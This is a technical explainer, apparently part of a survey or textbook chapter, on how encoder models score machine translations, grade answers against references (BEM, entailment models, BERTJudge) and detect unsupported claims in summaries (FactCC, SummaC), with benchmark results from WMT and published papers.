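BLEURT can only score English, and its input doesn't include the source text being translated. COMET, which Rei and colleagues developed at the translation company Unbabel, removes both limitations. The original version uses the multilingual encoder XLM-R and takes the source, the translation and the reference as input.

1. Encode the three texts separately, like a bi-encoder, with the smaller XLM-R.
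2. For each token, take a weighted sum of its vectors from all the layers. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to pick a layer by hand as in BERTScore.
3. Average the token vectors of each text to get three vectors: *s* for the source, *h* for the translation and *r* for the reference.
4. Join six vectors into one long vector, *x* = [*h*; *r*; *h*⊙*s*; *h*⊙*r*; |*h* − *s*|; |*h* − *r*|], where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.
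5. Feed *x*, which has 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers, to a small feed-forward network that outputs the score. The loss is again the squared difference from the human rating.

The input includes the products and differences because a match between two texts is hard to detect from their vectors alone. A linear layer given only *h* and *r* would add a contribution from each, and no such sum measures agreement. Suppose that two coordinates of *h* are (0.8, −0.2) and the same two of *r* are (0.7, 0.5). The products are (0.56, −0.10) and the absolute differences are (0.1, 0.7). The texts agree on the first coordinate, where the product is positive and the difference is small, and disagree on the second, where the product is negative and the difference is larger.

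The source vector *s* doesn't appear in *x* by itself. When Rei and colleagues added it to one version, results improved for only 8 of 18 language pairs, and by an average of 0.0009 in Kendall's τ. They think the reference carries the most important information, partly because XLM-R's vectors for different languages aren't well aligned.

The new network starts with random weights, so for the first pass through the data they trained only that network and kept the encoder and the layer weights fixed. They then trained everything together, with a lower learning rate for the encoder so that it would keep what it had learned in pretraining.

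They trained two regression models. One predicted HTER, the amount of editing a person needs to correct the translation, from 173,000 examples. The other predicted MQM scores from only 12,000 translated customer-support messages. A third model, COMET-RANK, learned from WMT's pairs of better and worse translations and had no regression head. For a better translation *h*⁺ and a worse one *h*⁻, its loss was

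max{0, *d*(*s*, *h*⁺) − *d*(*s*, *h*⁻) + ε} + max{0, *d*(*r*, *h*⁺) − *d*(*r*, *h*⁻) + ε},

where *d* is the distance between two vectors and ε is a margin. This moves good translations closer to both the source and the reference than bad ones. The score of a new translation depends only on its two distances.

On the 2019 WMT data, the average Kendall's τ over eight languages translated from English was 0.59 for COMET-RANK, 0.52 for the MQM model, 0.50 for the HTER model and 0.36 for BLEU. BERTScore, which isn't trained on ratings, got 0.50 with the same encoder. Training on ratings therefore helped, but much more when the ratings came from earlier rounds of the same competition than when they came from customer support. For translation into English, the differences were small. COMET-RANK and the larger BLEURT both averaged 0.33, and BERTScore averaged 0.32.

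To measure how much the source text helps, Rei and colleagues trained COMET-RANK with and without it, using only translations out of English. Including the source raised τ by 0.02 to 0.05 on translations out of English and by 0.11 to 0.16 on translations into English. The second gain probably overstates how much the source helps in general, because the version without it was fine-tuned on no English text.

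COMET-22 is the version that most people now compare against. It uses the larger XLM-R and was trained on direct assessment (DA) scores from 2017 to 2019 and another set of rated translations.

### CometKiwi and xCOMET: no reference, and marked errors

Reference translations are expensive, and a company translating new documents doesn't have any. CometKiwi, from Unbabel and Instituto Superior Técnico, scores a translation against its source alone. Lavie and colleagues compare its design to BLEURT's, with the source in place of the reference. It is a cross-encoder, which reads the source and translation together, whereas COMET encodes the texts separately and compares only their averaged vectors. CometKiwi's encoder is InfoXLM, a relative of XLM-R whose pretraining also included pairs of translated sentences. It has 550 million parameters, according to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench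 Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025). The 2022 version of CometKiwi was fine-tuned on the same ratings as COMET-22.

A translator can't work out what to fix from a single score. Lavie and colleagues give the example of the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!". A regression model might give this translation 25 out of 100, while an error-span model should mark "I" and "Spanish" as errors.

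xCOMET does both jobs. Besides the regression head on the pooled vector, it has a second head that reads every token's vector and predicts whether the token belongs to no error or to a minor, major or critical one. Adjacent tokens with an error label form a span. MQM annotations supply the labels for this head, since the annotators mark where each error is. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives the size of the largest xCOMET as 11 billion parameters, which makes it one of the few very large encoders in use. It normally reads source, translation and reference, but it can also run without the reference, as in *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of how language models revise translations.

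An encoder suits the task of marking error spans because it labels each token in place. A generative model has to write out the faulty words, which software must then find in the translation. Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the error spans in one English–German dataset occurred more than once in the text, often because the span was a comma or a short common word. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, Google's open generative model, to include the neighbouring words whenever a span was ambiguous. Their 27-billion-parameter model, GemSpanEval, was competitive with xCOMET at finding errors.

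### MetricX: from an encoder-decoder to a converted generator

Google's MetricX has been COMET's main rival. Up to the 2024 version, it used mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model with 13 billion parameters. In mT5, the encoder reads the input and the decoder normally writes text, but MetricX outputs a score on the MQM scale, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst.

MetricX-25 replaces mT5 with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a decoder. Juraska and colleagues copied Gemma's weights into an encoder of the same shape, averaged the output vectors and added a regression head. The converted model worked well without any masked training to adapt it, even though Weller and colleagues had found that a converted decoder still lagged behind a true encoder on entailment after 50 billion tokens of such training. However, Juraska and colleagues didn't compare it to an unconverted Gemma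 with the same regression head, so we can't tell how much the two-way attention contributed.

MetricX's input names the two languages and then gives the source, the reference if there is one, and the translation. The last line specifies which kind of score to predict, MQM or ESA. The model is fine-tuned first on z-normalised DA scores, which are plentiful but noisy, and then on equal amounts of MQM and DA data, with the DA scores converted to the MQM scale. Like BLEURT, it also trains on some synthetic bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source and translations with missing text or punctuation.

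Juraska and colleagues found that training in two stages, on DA and then MQM, worked better than training on either alone. They measured pairwise accuracy among translations of the same source in the 2024 MQM data. For Japanese to Chinese, accuracy was 54.5% with DA alone, 56.4% with MQM alone, and 58.2% with both stages. For English to German, the figures were 50.4%, 54.7% and 55.7%. They ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

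MetricX-25 also beat MetricX-24 on single segments in all three language pairs with MQM ratings, by 57.7% to 53.9% on Japanese to Chinese and by smaller margins on the other two. At ranking whole systems, it was better on one pair and worse on two. Without the reference, its score fell by about a point or less, except on English to Spanish, where it rose slightly.

### What the 2025 WMT evaluation found

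The 2025 competition was a harder test than earlier ones. It covered 16 language pairs, 14 of them with references, and about 20 translation systems per pair. The organisers chose source texts that were difficult to translate, and each segment was closer to a paragraph than a sentence. Human raters used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for the other two. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic scorers with these ratings, using one measure for whole systems and another for single segments.

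The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of translation systems, it computes a p-value for the difference in human scores, *p*ₕ, and another for the difference in the metric's scores, *p*ₘ. The pair contributes 1 − |*p*ₕ − *p*ₘ|, so a metric scores lower when it clearly separates two systems that the human ratings do not.

The segment-level measure is pairwise accuracy among translations of the same source, with credit for correctly predicted ties. If the rater gave two translations equal scores, the metric's scores must also be tied to count as correct. Most metrics almost never output exactly equal scores, so the organisers set a threshold for each metric and count any smaller difference as a tie.

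The table gives a selection of the results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Scorer | Kind | Uses reference | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge (OpenAI o3) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
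| YiSi-1 | encoder similarity, no ratings | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character overlap | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | encoder similarity, no ratings | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Gemma 3 as encoder, trained on ratings | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | encoder trained on ratings | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | encoder trained on ratings, sees only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
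| CometKiwi-22 | encoder trained on ratings | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

LLM judges were the best at scoring whole systems. For single segments, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, which resembles BERTScore but gives rarer words more weight, chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, and BERTScore. None of the three was trained on human ratings. Metrics trained on ratings had done well in the preceding years, and Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising. COMET-22 also tied with MetricX-25-Ref on segments, though it is about a twentieth of the size. CometKiwi did worse than Sentinel-cand, a model deliberately denied the source text, which it would need to assess a translation's accuracy.

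At the segment level, YiSi-1 leads narrowly, getting about two more pairs right in every hundred than COMET-22 and one more than TASER-Ref. Some of the low scores for LLM judges may also come from the way the measure handles ties. Sentinel-src is given only the source, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Its accuracy of 0.193 must therefore be the share of pairs that the raters tied. A metric that never called a tie and ordered translations at random would get about half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of 0.40. Claude 4 scored below that, but it ranks systems so well that poor assessment of quality is an unlikely cause. A likelier one is that prompted models often give round numbers, which produce ties. The organisers' threshold can turn small differences into ties, but it can't break existing ones.

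The trained metrics were weak at scoring whole systems partly because several of the translation systems had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics, COMET in particular. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25-Ref from 0.727 to 0.749, while GPT-4.1 fell from 0.849 to 0.840. This halves COMET-22's gap to GPT-4.1, from 0.140 to 0.070. CometKiwi only reached 0.551, so tuning doesn't explain its poor result.

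Lavie and colleagues suggest other causes, including the long segments, difficult texts and wider range of languages, but they didn't test these separately. Length is a plausible cause, because COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on WMT's ratings, which up to 2024 were mostly of single sentences.

The similarity metrics need good references. Human raters ranked the reference above every system in some language pairs and in the middle of the systems in others. System-level agreement was lower in the second group than in the first, by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.148 for BERTScore, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22, which can also use the source text.

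On the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, LLM judges again did best at scoring whole systems. GEMBA-v2 reached 0.764, compared with 0.583 for MetricX-25 and 0.517 for CometKiwi. The top scores on single segments were close, with 0.528 for TASER-Ref, 0.514 for MetricX-25 and 0.512 for GEMBA-v2. CometKiwi got 0.485. A large encoder trained on ratings can thus still compete with LLM judges at scoring single translations without a reference, though CometKiwi no longer does.

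Lavie and colleagues also worked out how large the gap between two systems' scores must be for 80% confidence that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. The gap is about 0.017 for COMET-22, 0.048 for CometKiwi, 0.014 for BERTScore and 3.0 for BLEU. These thresholds are averages over many languages, and they don't replace a significance test.

### The 2026 round

WMT (2026) widened the evaluation to 21 language pairs and added a task in which the scorer only decides whether a segment is free of errors. In its new human scoring method, contrastive ESA, raters see three translations side by side while they mark errors and give scores. This should make comparisons between translations of the same source more consistent. The references are now machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected. Metrics that measure similarity to a reference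 may favour whichever system produced the original translation, so YiSi-1 and BERTScore may not repeat their strong 2025 results.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the 2026 findings, whose title describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". That would be a change from 2025, when large proprietary models led in evaluating whole systems. *CompactQE* (2026) had already argued that open generative models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can be a practical alternative, and had used a single prompt to get both scores and MQM-style error annotations from them.

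At least one entrant used a proprietary model but tried to limit the cost. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning and asked it only for a score, not a list of errors. While developing the prompt, they discarded any version that did no better than CometKiwi and xCOMET. Scoring the official test set still took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

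## How does an encoder judge whether an answer is correct?

Translation quality varies by degree, so translation metrics predict a rating. Most benchmark questions have right and wrong answers, and the benchmark supplies at least one right answer as a reference. The scorer only has to classify whether the generator's answer agrees with that reference.

### Why exact match rejects right answers

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference, usually ignoring case, punctuation, and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). If there are several references, the best match counts.

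Both measures fail even on short answers copied from a passage. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both measures give 0 to "Napoleon" when the reference is "Napoleon's" and to "0.5–1.4 m" when the reference is "50–140 cm". Yet "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim.

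No F1 threshold can separate every correct answer from every incorrect one, because the two can have the same score. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden" and is correct. "2021" also has an F1 of 0.5 against "Jan 20, 2021", but it is wrong under the paper's rules, which require dates to be exact.

Exact match became much less reliable when chatbots began answering in whole sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions by hand. OpenAI's InstructGPT, prompted without examples, was 12.6% accurate by exact match and 71.4% accurate by human judgment. The exact-match ranking of the systems also agreed poorly with the human ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.23). The effect on rankings depends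 on the dataset, though. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human verdicts on five systems and found that the rankings differed on the Natural Questions dataset but were identical on TriviaQA.

String matching is still in use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact match for one dataset, an LLM judge for several others, and Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two expressions are equal, for mathematics. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that related studies judge correctness by different and often incompatible criteria, so their accuracies are hard to compare.

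### Answer equivalence as classification

Bulian and colleagues replaced string similarity with a yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer could stand in for the reference. They call an answer equivalent if it contains at least the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. The relation is asymmetric because an answer can add a useful detail to the reference but cannot leave out a detail the reference contains.

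Whether one answer can replace another also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring.

To produce the labels, raters read a question, the passage, the reference answer and a candidate answer. They first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer and, if not, whether it would convey at least the same information as the reference. Two raters of the same example agreed 92% of the time. The raters judged 55% of the candidates equivalent to the reference, although exact match had rejected every candidate.

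The resulting scorer, BEM (BERT matching), is the smaller BERT fine-tuned as a cross-encoder on 9,090 of these examples. It takes the candidate, the reference and the question, with separator tokens between them, and outputs the probability that the two answers are equivalent. The training candidates came from five question-answering models. Each was trained on four fifths of SQuAD's training questions and then answered the remaining fifth, so the candidates contain real model mistakes. Fine-tuning took less than five minutes on one of Google's AI processors.

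The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human ones on 5,831 test examples.

| Scorer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 70.9 |
| BLEURT | 73.0 |
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 76.0 |
| Token F1, tuned threshold | 82.9 |
| BEM | 89.7 |

The best F1 threshold was 0.2, which accepts almost any answer that shares a word or two with the reference. That works on SQuAD because most wrong answers there share no words with the reference.

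Bulian and colleagues also varied BEM's input. On answers from one of the test systems, its accuracy was 89.3% with only the two answers, 90.7% with the question added, and 89.5% with the passage added as well. They suggest that the passage didn't help because it is long, mostly irrelevant, and needed in too few training examples for the model to learn to use it. They estimate that only 2–3% of examples require close reading of the passage.

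BEM makes a benchmark less dependent on having many reference answers. Human judges rated an older system, BiDAF, 83.3% accurate. With all of SQuAD's references, F1 gave it 80.8% and BEM gave it 84.6%. With a single reference, F1 fell to 73.3%, while BEM fell only to 80.4%.

BEM can also help decide how many candidate answers a system should show. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns enough candidates to include a correct one at a chosen rate. To reach a rate of 90%, a system calibrated using exact match with SQuAD's reference answers had to return 11.3 answers on average. With BEM, the average fell to 4.3 because BEM accepts correct answers near the top of the list that exact match rejects.

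### BEM on longer answers

BEM has performed well on some new data. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, found that BEM agreed with human verdicts in 96% of cases, against 68% for exact match.

Kamalloo and colleagues found that BEM's ranking of 12 systems agreed with the human ranking much better than exact match's did, with a τ of 0.70, but BEM did worse on InstructGPT and put its two versions in the wrong order. People judged 71.4% of answers correct for the version prompted without examples and 75.8% for the version prompted with 64 examples, while BEM judged 63.5% and 59.5% correct.

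The version without examples wrote long answers, some with made-up details. Kamalloo and colleagues classed 47 of its 86 wrong answers as unsupported by any source. BEM accepted 18 of those 47, while GPT-4, used as a judge, accepted 9. BEM was also too strict. People accepted about 215 of this version's answers. BEM accepted about 191, of which at least 18 were wrong, so it must have rejected at least 42 right answers, or about a fifth of them. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the accuracy figure, which makes BEM look closer to human judgement than it was.

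This weakness is unsurprising in a model trained only on phrases copied from passages. Bulian and colleagues had noticed that BEM generally accepts an answer that adds details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, whether or not the details are true.

Li and colleagues also found BEM unstable across question styles. Their alternative, PEDANTS, uses a set of small logistic regression classifiers instead of an encoder. These take word counts and token overlap as input, predict the type of question and which rule from trivia competitions applies, and then give a verdict. PEDANTS can therefore require an exact match for a date but accept a nickname. They report that it is more stable than BEM, though they still found GPT-4 the strongest judge.

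### Entailment models as graders

In principle, an entailment model suits long answers better. A full-sentence answer usually says more than the reference, so the two aren't equivalent, but a correct answer should still entail the reference. The generated answer is therefore the premise, the text from which the reference should follow. The same kind of model can check a summary against its source, but in that case the source is the premise.

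Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested this with the larger DeBERTaV3, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 885,000 entailment pairs from 33 datasets. They did not train it further. The premise is the question plus the generator's answer, and the hypothesis is the question plus the reference. The score is the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.

Repeating the question matters because many reference answers are meaningless without it. For example, the reference answer to whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality is "yes". A generator answered that both men were American, which entails "yes" only when "yes" is read as an answer to the question.

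The model sometimes missed a reference that appeared word for word inside a long answer, so Balamurali and Cheng added a flag that is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise. They combine the two as

*z* = *w*₁ · entailment + *w*₂ · flag, P(correct) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and accept the answer if P exceeds 0.5. Logistic regression set the weights, using 5,000 separate questions. (In practice the formula also needs a negative constant. With positive weights and no constant, P could never fall below 0.5.)

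Balamurali and Cheng gave 600 questions from five datasets to five generators, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Three people judged each of the 3,000 answers, and the majority verdict became the label. In the table, the Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts, and is 0 if they are unrelated. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy, F1 and correlation.

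| Scorer | Accuracy (%) | Matthews correlation | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment with flag | 84.5 | 0.66 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6 | 0.64 | 13 | 18 |
| Entailment alone | 83.6 | 0.65 | 9 | 19 |
| BEM | 82.3 | 0.55 | 32 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 56.2 | 0.00 | – | – |

The same arithmetic implies that about 73% of the answers were right, so a scorer that accepted every answer would be 73% accurate. None of the scorers did very well compared with that baseline. BEM's accuracy is close to the others', but it accepted almost a third of the wrong answers, while the entailment model accepted about a tenth. That difference matters far more for filtering out wrong answers than the one-point gap in accuracy.

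The entailment model with the flag made 27 fewer errors than GPT-4o in 3,000 answers, which is close to a tie. The abstract gives 89.9% for both, but the detailed results don't support that figure. The comparison was also a weak test of LLM judges, because Balamurali and Cheng made them output a single digit with no reasoning. Llama's verdicts were unrelated to the human ones in this set-up. Newer judges do better on other data. *DocScope* (2026) tested several large models on 150 answers about long documents, and each matched the human verdicts more than 96% of the time. Nobody has run the entailment model on those answers, but 83.6% probably understates what an LLM judge can now do.

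Performance also varied by subject. On questions from medical exams, the four best scorers were right only 65–74% of the time. BEM did best on SQuAD, the source of its training data.

### BERT-as-a-Judge: how it works

BEM learned from 9,090 short answers by older systems, and the entailment model learned from no graded answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder on about a million answers from current generators. On Hugging Face, artefactory distributes this encoder as BERTJudge.

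The answers came from 36 open generators, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 English benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are multiple choice, four require finding the answer in a passage (extraction), and five consist of mathematics problems. Each generator could reason first but was instructed to finish with a line reading "Final answer:" and then its answer.

An LLM, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, then labelled every answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference. Eleven people checked a random sample of 3,212 answers and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of them. About a third of the 80 disagreements involved answers that could reasonably be labelled either way. Misreadings by people accounted for 19% and misreadings by Nemotron for 17%.

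The encoder is the smallest EuroBERT (210 million parameters), whose long input limit lets it read a generator's whole response instead of an extracted phrase. It takes the question, the candidate response and the reference answer, and outputs the probability that the response is correct. It was trained with binary cross-entropy loss against Nemotron's labels, using only the seven benchmarks that come with a training set. Training took one pass over the data and about 20 GPU-hours.

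### BERTJudge against pattern matching

The usual alternative is pattern matching, in which software searches the response for the "Final answer:" line and compares what follows with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE for extraction and Math-Verify for mathematics.

Either step can fail. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3 70B left out the line or wrote it in the wrong form in 92% of its responses. Qwen-3 32B nearly always included the line on multiple-choice questions, but what followed often didn't match the reference exactly. Pattern matching underestimated its accuracy on those questions by 24 points, and the model fell 18 places in the ranking of the 36 generators. A ranking based on pattern matching therefore partly measures how well a generator follows formatting instructions.

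The table shows how often each scorer's verdict matched Nemotron's label, as an average over the benchmarks in each group.

| Scorer | Parameters (billions) | Multiple choice (%) | Extraction (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | – | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen-3, as released | 0.6 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 92.6 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 97.4 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
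| Qwen-3, as released | 14 | 98.0 | 84.5 | 94.9 |
| BERTJudge | 0.21 | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |

BERTJudge's training and test labels both come from Nemotron, so it may have learned Nemotron's mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. The human annotations limit the size of this effect. If people and Nemotron disagree on a share *d* of the answers, switching from Nemotron's labels to human ones can change a scorer's accuracy by at most *d*. In the human sample, *d* was about 3.2% for multiple choice and extraction and 1.3% for mathematics. Even if BERTJudge were wrong on every disputed answer and pattern matching were right on all of them, BERTJudge would still lead by about 2.5 points on multiple choice, 10 on extraction and 4 on mathematics, so Nemotron's mistakes cannot fully explain its advantage.

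Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate accuracy against human labels as

*A*ₕ = (2ρ − 1)*A*ₛ + 1 − ρ,

where *A*ₛ is the accuracy against Nemotron's labels and ρ is the agreement between Nemotron and people. For multiple choice, this turns 97.7% into 94.6%. The formula assumes that BERTJudge agrees with Nemotron just as often when Nemotron is wrong as when it is right. If BERTJudge instead copied every one of Nemotron's mistakes, the result would be 94.5%, so the assumption hardly matters here.

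### BERTJudge against other models

The shared labels matter more for the comparison with LLM judges, where the gaps are often under a point. Gemma-3 and the larger Qwen-3 had no training on Nemotron's verdicts, so BERTJudge had an advantage in matching those verdicts on borderline answers. BERTJudge's overall lead over Gemma-3 in extraction comes entirely from the two benchmarks it trained on, where it averaged 90% and Gemma-3 85%. On the two it hadn't trained on, Gemma-3 led with 91% to BERTJudge's 88%.

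The fine-tuned Qwen-3 is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same labels. BERTJudge beat it in all three groups with about a third of the parameters, though Qwen-3 did better on three benchmarks that neither had trained on (CoQA, DROP and ASDiv). Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave both models the same training compute, so Qwen-3, being larger, could process only about a third as many examples. Having fewer examples probably doesn't explain why it lost on multiple choice and mathematics, because BERTJudge did about as well in those groups with 100,000 examples as with a million. BERTJudge improved noticeably with more data only on extraction.

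BLEURT's accuracy was only 15% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 26% on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems. Its smaller and larger versions had accuracies within 0.1 points of each other on all 15 benchmarks, and on each one the accuracy was almost exactly the share of responses that were wrong. The simplest explanation, though Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues don't give it, is that BLEURT scored nearly every response below 0.5 and so rejected nearly all of them. If that is right, 0.5 is a bad threshold for BLEURT, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether BLEURT gives higher scores to correct answers. Bulian and colleagues' results for F1 show how much a tuned threshold can help.

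The hardest mathematics problems come from the AIME, an American school competition. The generators got so few of these right that a scorer that rejected every answer would be about 80% accurate on the 2024 exam and 85% on the 2025 exam. BERTJudge reached 89.8% and 92.5%, which is only about 10 and 7.5 percentage points higher.

### Unseen benchmarks, generators and formats

BERTJudge did well on most of the eight benchmarks it hadn't trained on, scoring 98.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 95.1% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic problems. But these benchmarks resemble the training ones, since all 15 have short answers that a reader can check against a reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues make no claim about summaries, code or open-ended writing. After training only in English, BERTJudge also scored 95.8–97.9% on translations of one multiple-choice benchmark in 12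 languages. Matching answer letters takes little knowledge of a language, so extraction would be a better test.

To test how it handles unseen generators, the encoder was retrained without answers from four model families and then used to score those families' answers. Accuracy usually changed by less than a point. The largest drop was three points, for a small model on extraction.

BERTJudge performed well below its average in some cases. On the two AIME exams, it agreed with Nemotron on only 57–70% of the answers from Ministral-3, even when its training data included that model family. Each exam has just 30 problems, but the result was similar for all three model sizes. This may be because Ministral-3's responses to these problems rarely contained a readable "Final answer:" line, so the encoder had to find the result somewhere in a long calculation.

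The format of the training answers also affects accuracy. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues let the generators answer in any form, the standard BERTJudge scored 84.3% on extraction, while a version trained on free-form answers scored 91.6%. On formatted answers, the free-form version was less accurate than the standard one on extraction (85.8% against 89.2%) but almost as accurate on the other two groups. The researchers recommend the free-form version for general use.

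They also trained a version without the question in its input. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice, didn't change on mathematics, and fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on extraction. The encoder can compare a letter or a number directly with the reference, but whether two phrases mean the same thing often depends on the question, as Bulian and colleagues found with the retiring teachers. Leaving out the question makes the input shorter and lets the encoder grade answers to questions about images.

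### Combining BERTJudge with pattern matching

To save compute, the encoder can be run only when pattern matching fails to find a final answer. This is only slightly more accurate than pattern matching alone, though. The combination scored 90.5% on multiple choice, 75.2% on extraction and 89.9% on mathematics, much closer to pattern matching's scores than to BERTJudge's.

This is because many of the errors arise after the software has found the answer. On extraction tasks, the Gemma-3 generators with at least 4 billion parameters almost always wrote the final line correctly, but pattern matching still underestimated their accuracy by 28 to 31 points because their answers were wordier than the references. The combination never sends those answers to the encoder.

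### Thresholds and calibration

BERTJudge accepts a response if its estimated probability of being correct is above 0.5, but accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds because most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They are somewhat too extreme, which temperature scaling can correct by replacing σ(*s*) with σ(*s*/τ), where σ is the sigmoid function, *s* is the encoder's raw score, and τ is a constant chosen to fit the data (not Kendall's τ).

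With τ = 1.75, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got almost perfect calibration. A raw probability of 0.95 becomes 0.84, while 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the correction changes no verdicts at the usual threshold. But it matters to someone who wants to accept confident verdicts automatically and send the rest to a person. The calibration is measured against Nemotron's labels, which match human judgments only 97.5% of the time, so a corrected probability of 0.99 can't mean a 99% chance that a human would agree.

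## How does an encoder detect claims that a source does not support?

An entailment model can test whether a source supports a generated sentence. The source is the premise, the sentence is the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment is the score. Checking a summary of a news article against the article is a better test of faithfulness than comparing it with one reference summary, because an article has many acceptable summaries, and every claim in a faithful one follows from the article.

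Suppose an article reports that a company hired 40 people in May. The article entails "The company took on new staff" and contradicts "The company hired nobody in May". It neither entails nor contradicts "The company hired 40 engineers", because it doesn't mention their jobs. Researchers call both the contradiction and the unsupported addition hallucinations, and a faithfulness scorer should give both low scores.

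### Why the first attempts failed

Early results were barely better than chance. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI and, separately, on a fact-checking dataset called FEVER. They tested both models on 503 summary sentences, each paired with its whole news article. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful sentences a model accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The MNLI model reached 51.5% and the FEVER model 52.1%.

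One cause was the length of the articles. MNLI mostly pairs single sentences, while the test articles averaged 33 sentences, and BERT's 512-token input holds only about half of a 750-word article. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an entailment model gave a probability of 0.91 to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the article. The training data was probably another cause. Kryściński and colleagues had removed the neutral pairs, so their two models were never trained on a claim that its premise didn't address.

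### FactCC: training on synthetic errors

Labelling unsupported claims by hand was expensive and unreliable, so Kryściński and colleagues made their own training data by altering sentences from news articles with simple rules. They paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, and labelled the results consistent with the article. To make inconsistent examples, they negated a verb or swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, in one case turning "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". They chose these errors because real summarisers often made similar ones, such as dating a video game to 1970 where the article had the late 1970s.

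The rules produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent. FactCC is the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on these examples as a cross-encoder that takes the article and one sentence as input. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on the same 503 sentences.

FactCC was better at detecting the kinds of errors in its training data than other errors. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are hard to generate with rules. When Laban and colleagues tested it on other datasets, it scored 57.6% on one with very short, heavily reworded summaries and 59.4% on another that included such summaries.

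### SummaC: a matrix of sentence pairs

SummaC, by Laban and colleagues, goes back to ordinary entailment models but splits the article and the summary into sentences. It computes an entailment probability for every pair of article and summary sentences. These are the probabilities for the summary that scored 0.91 as a whole.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
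| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Column maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

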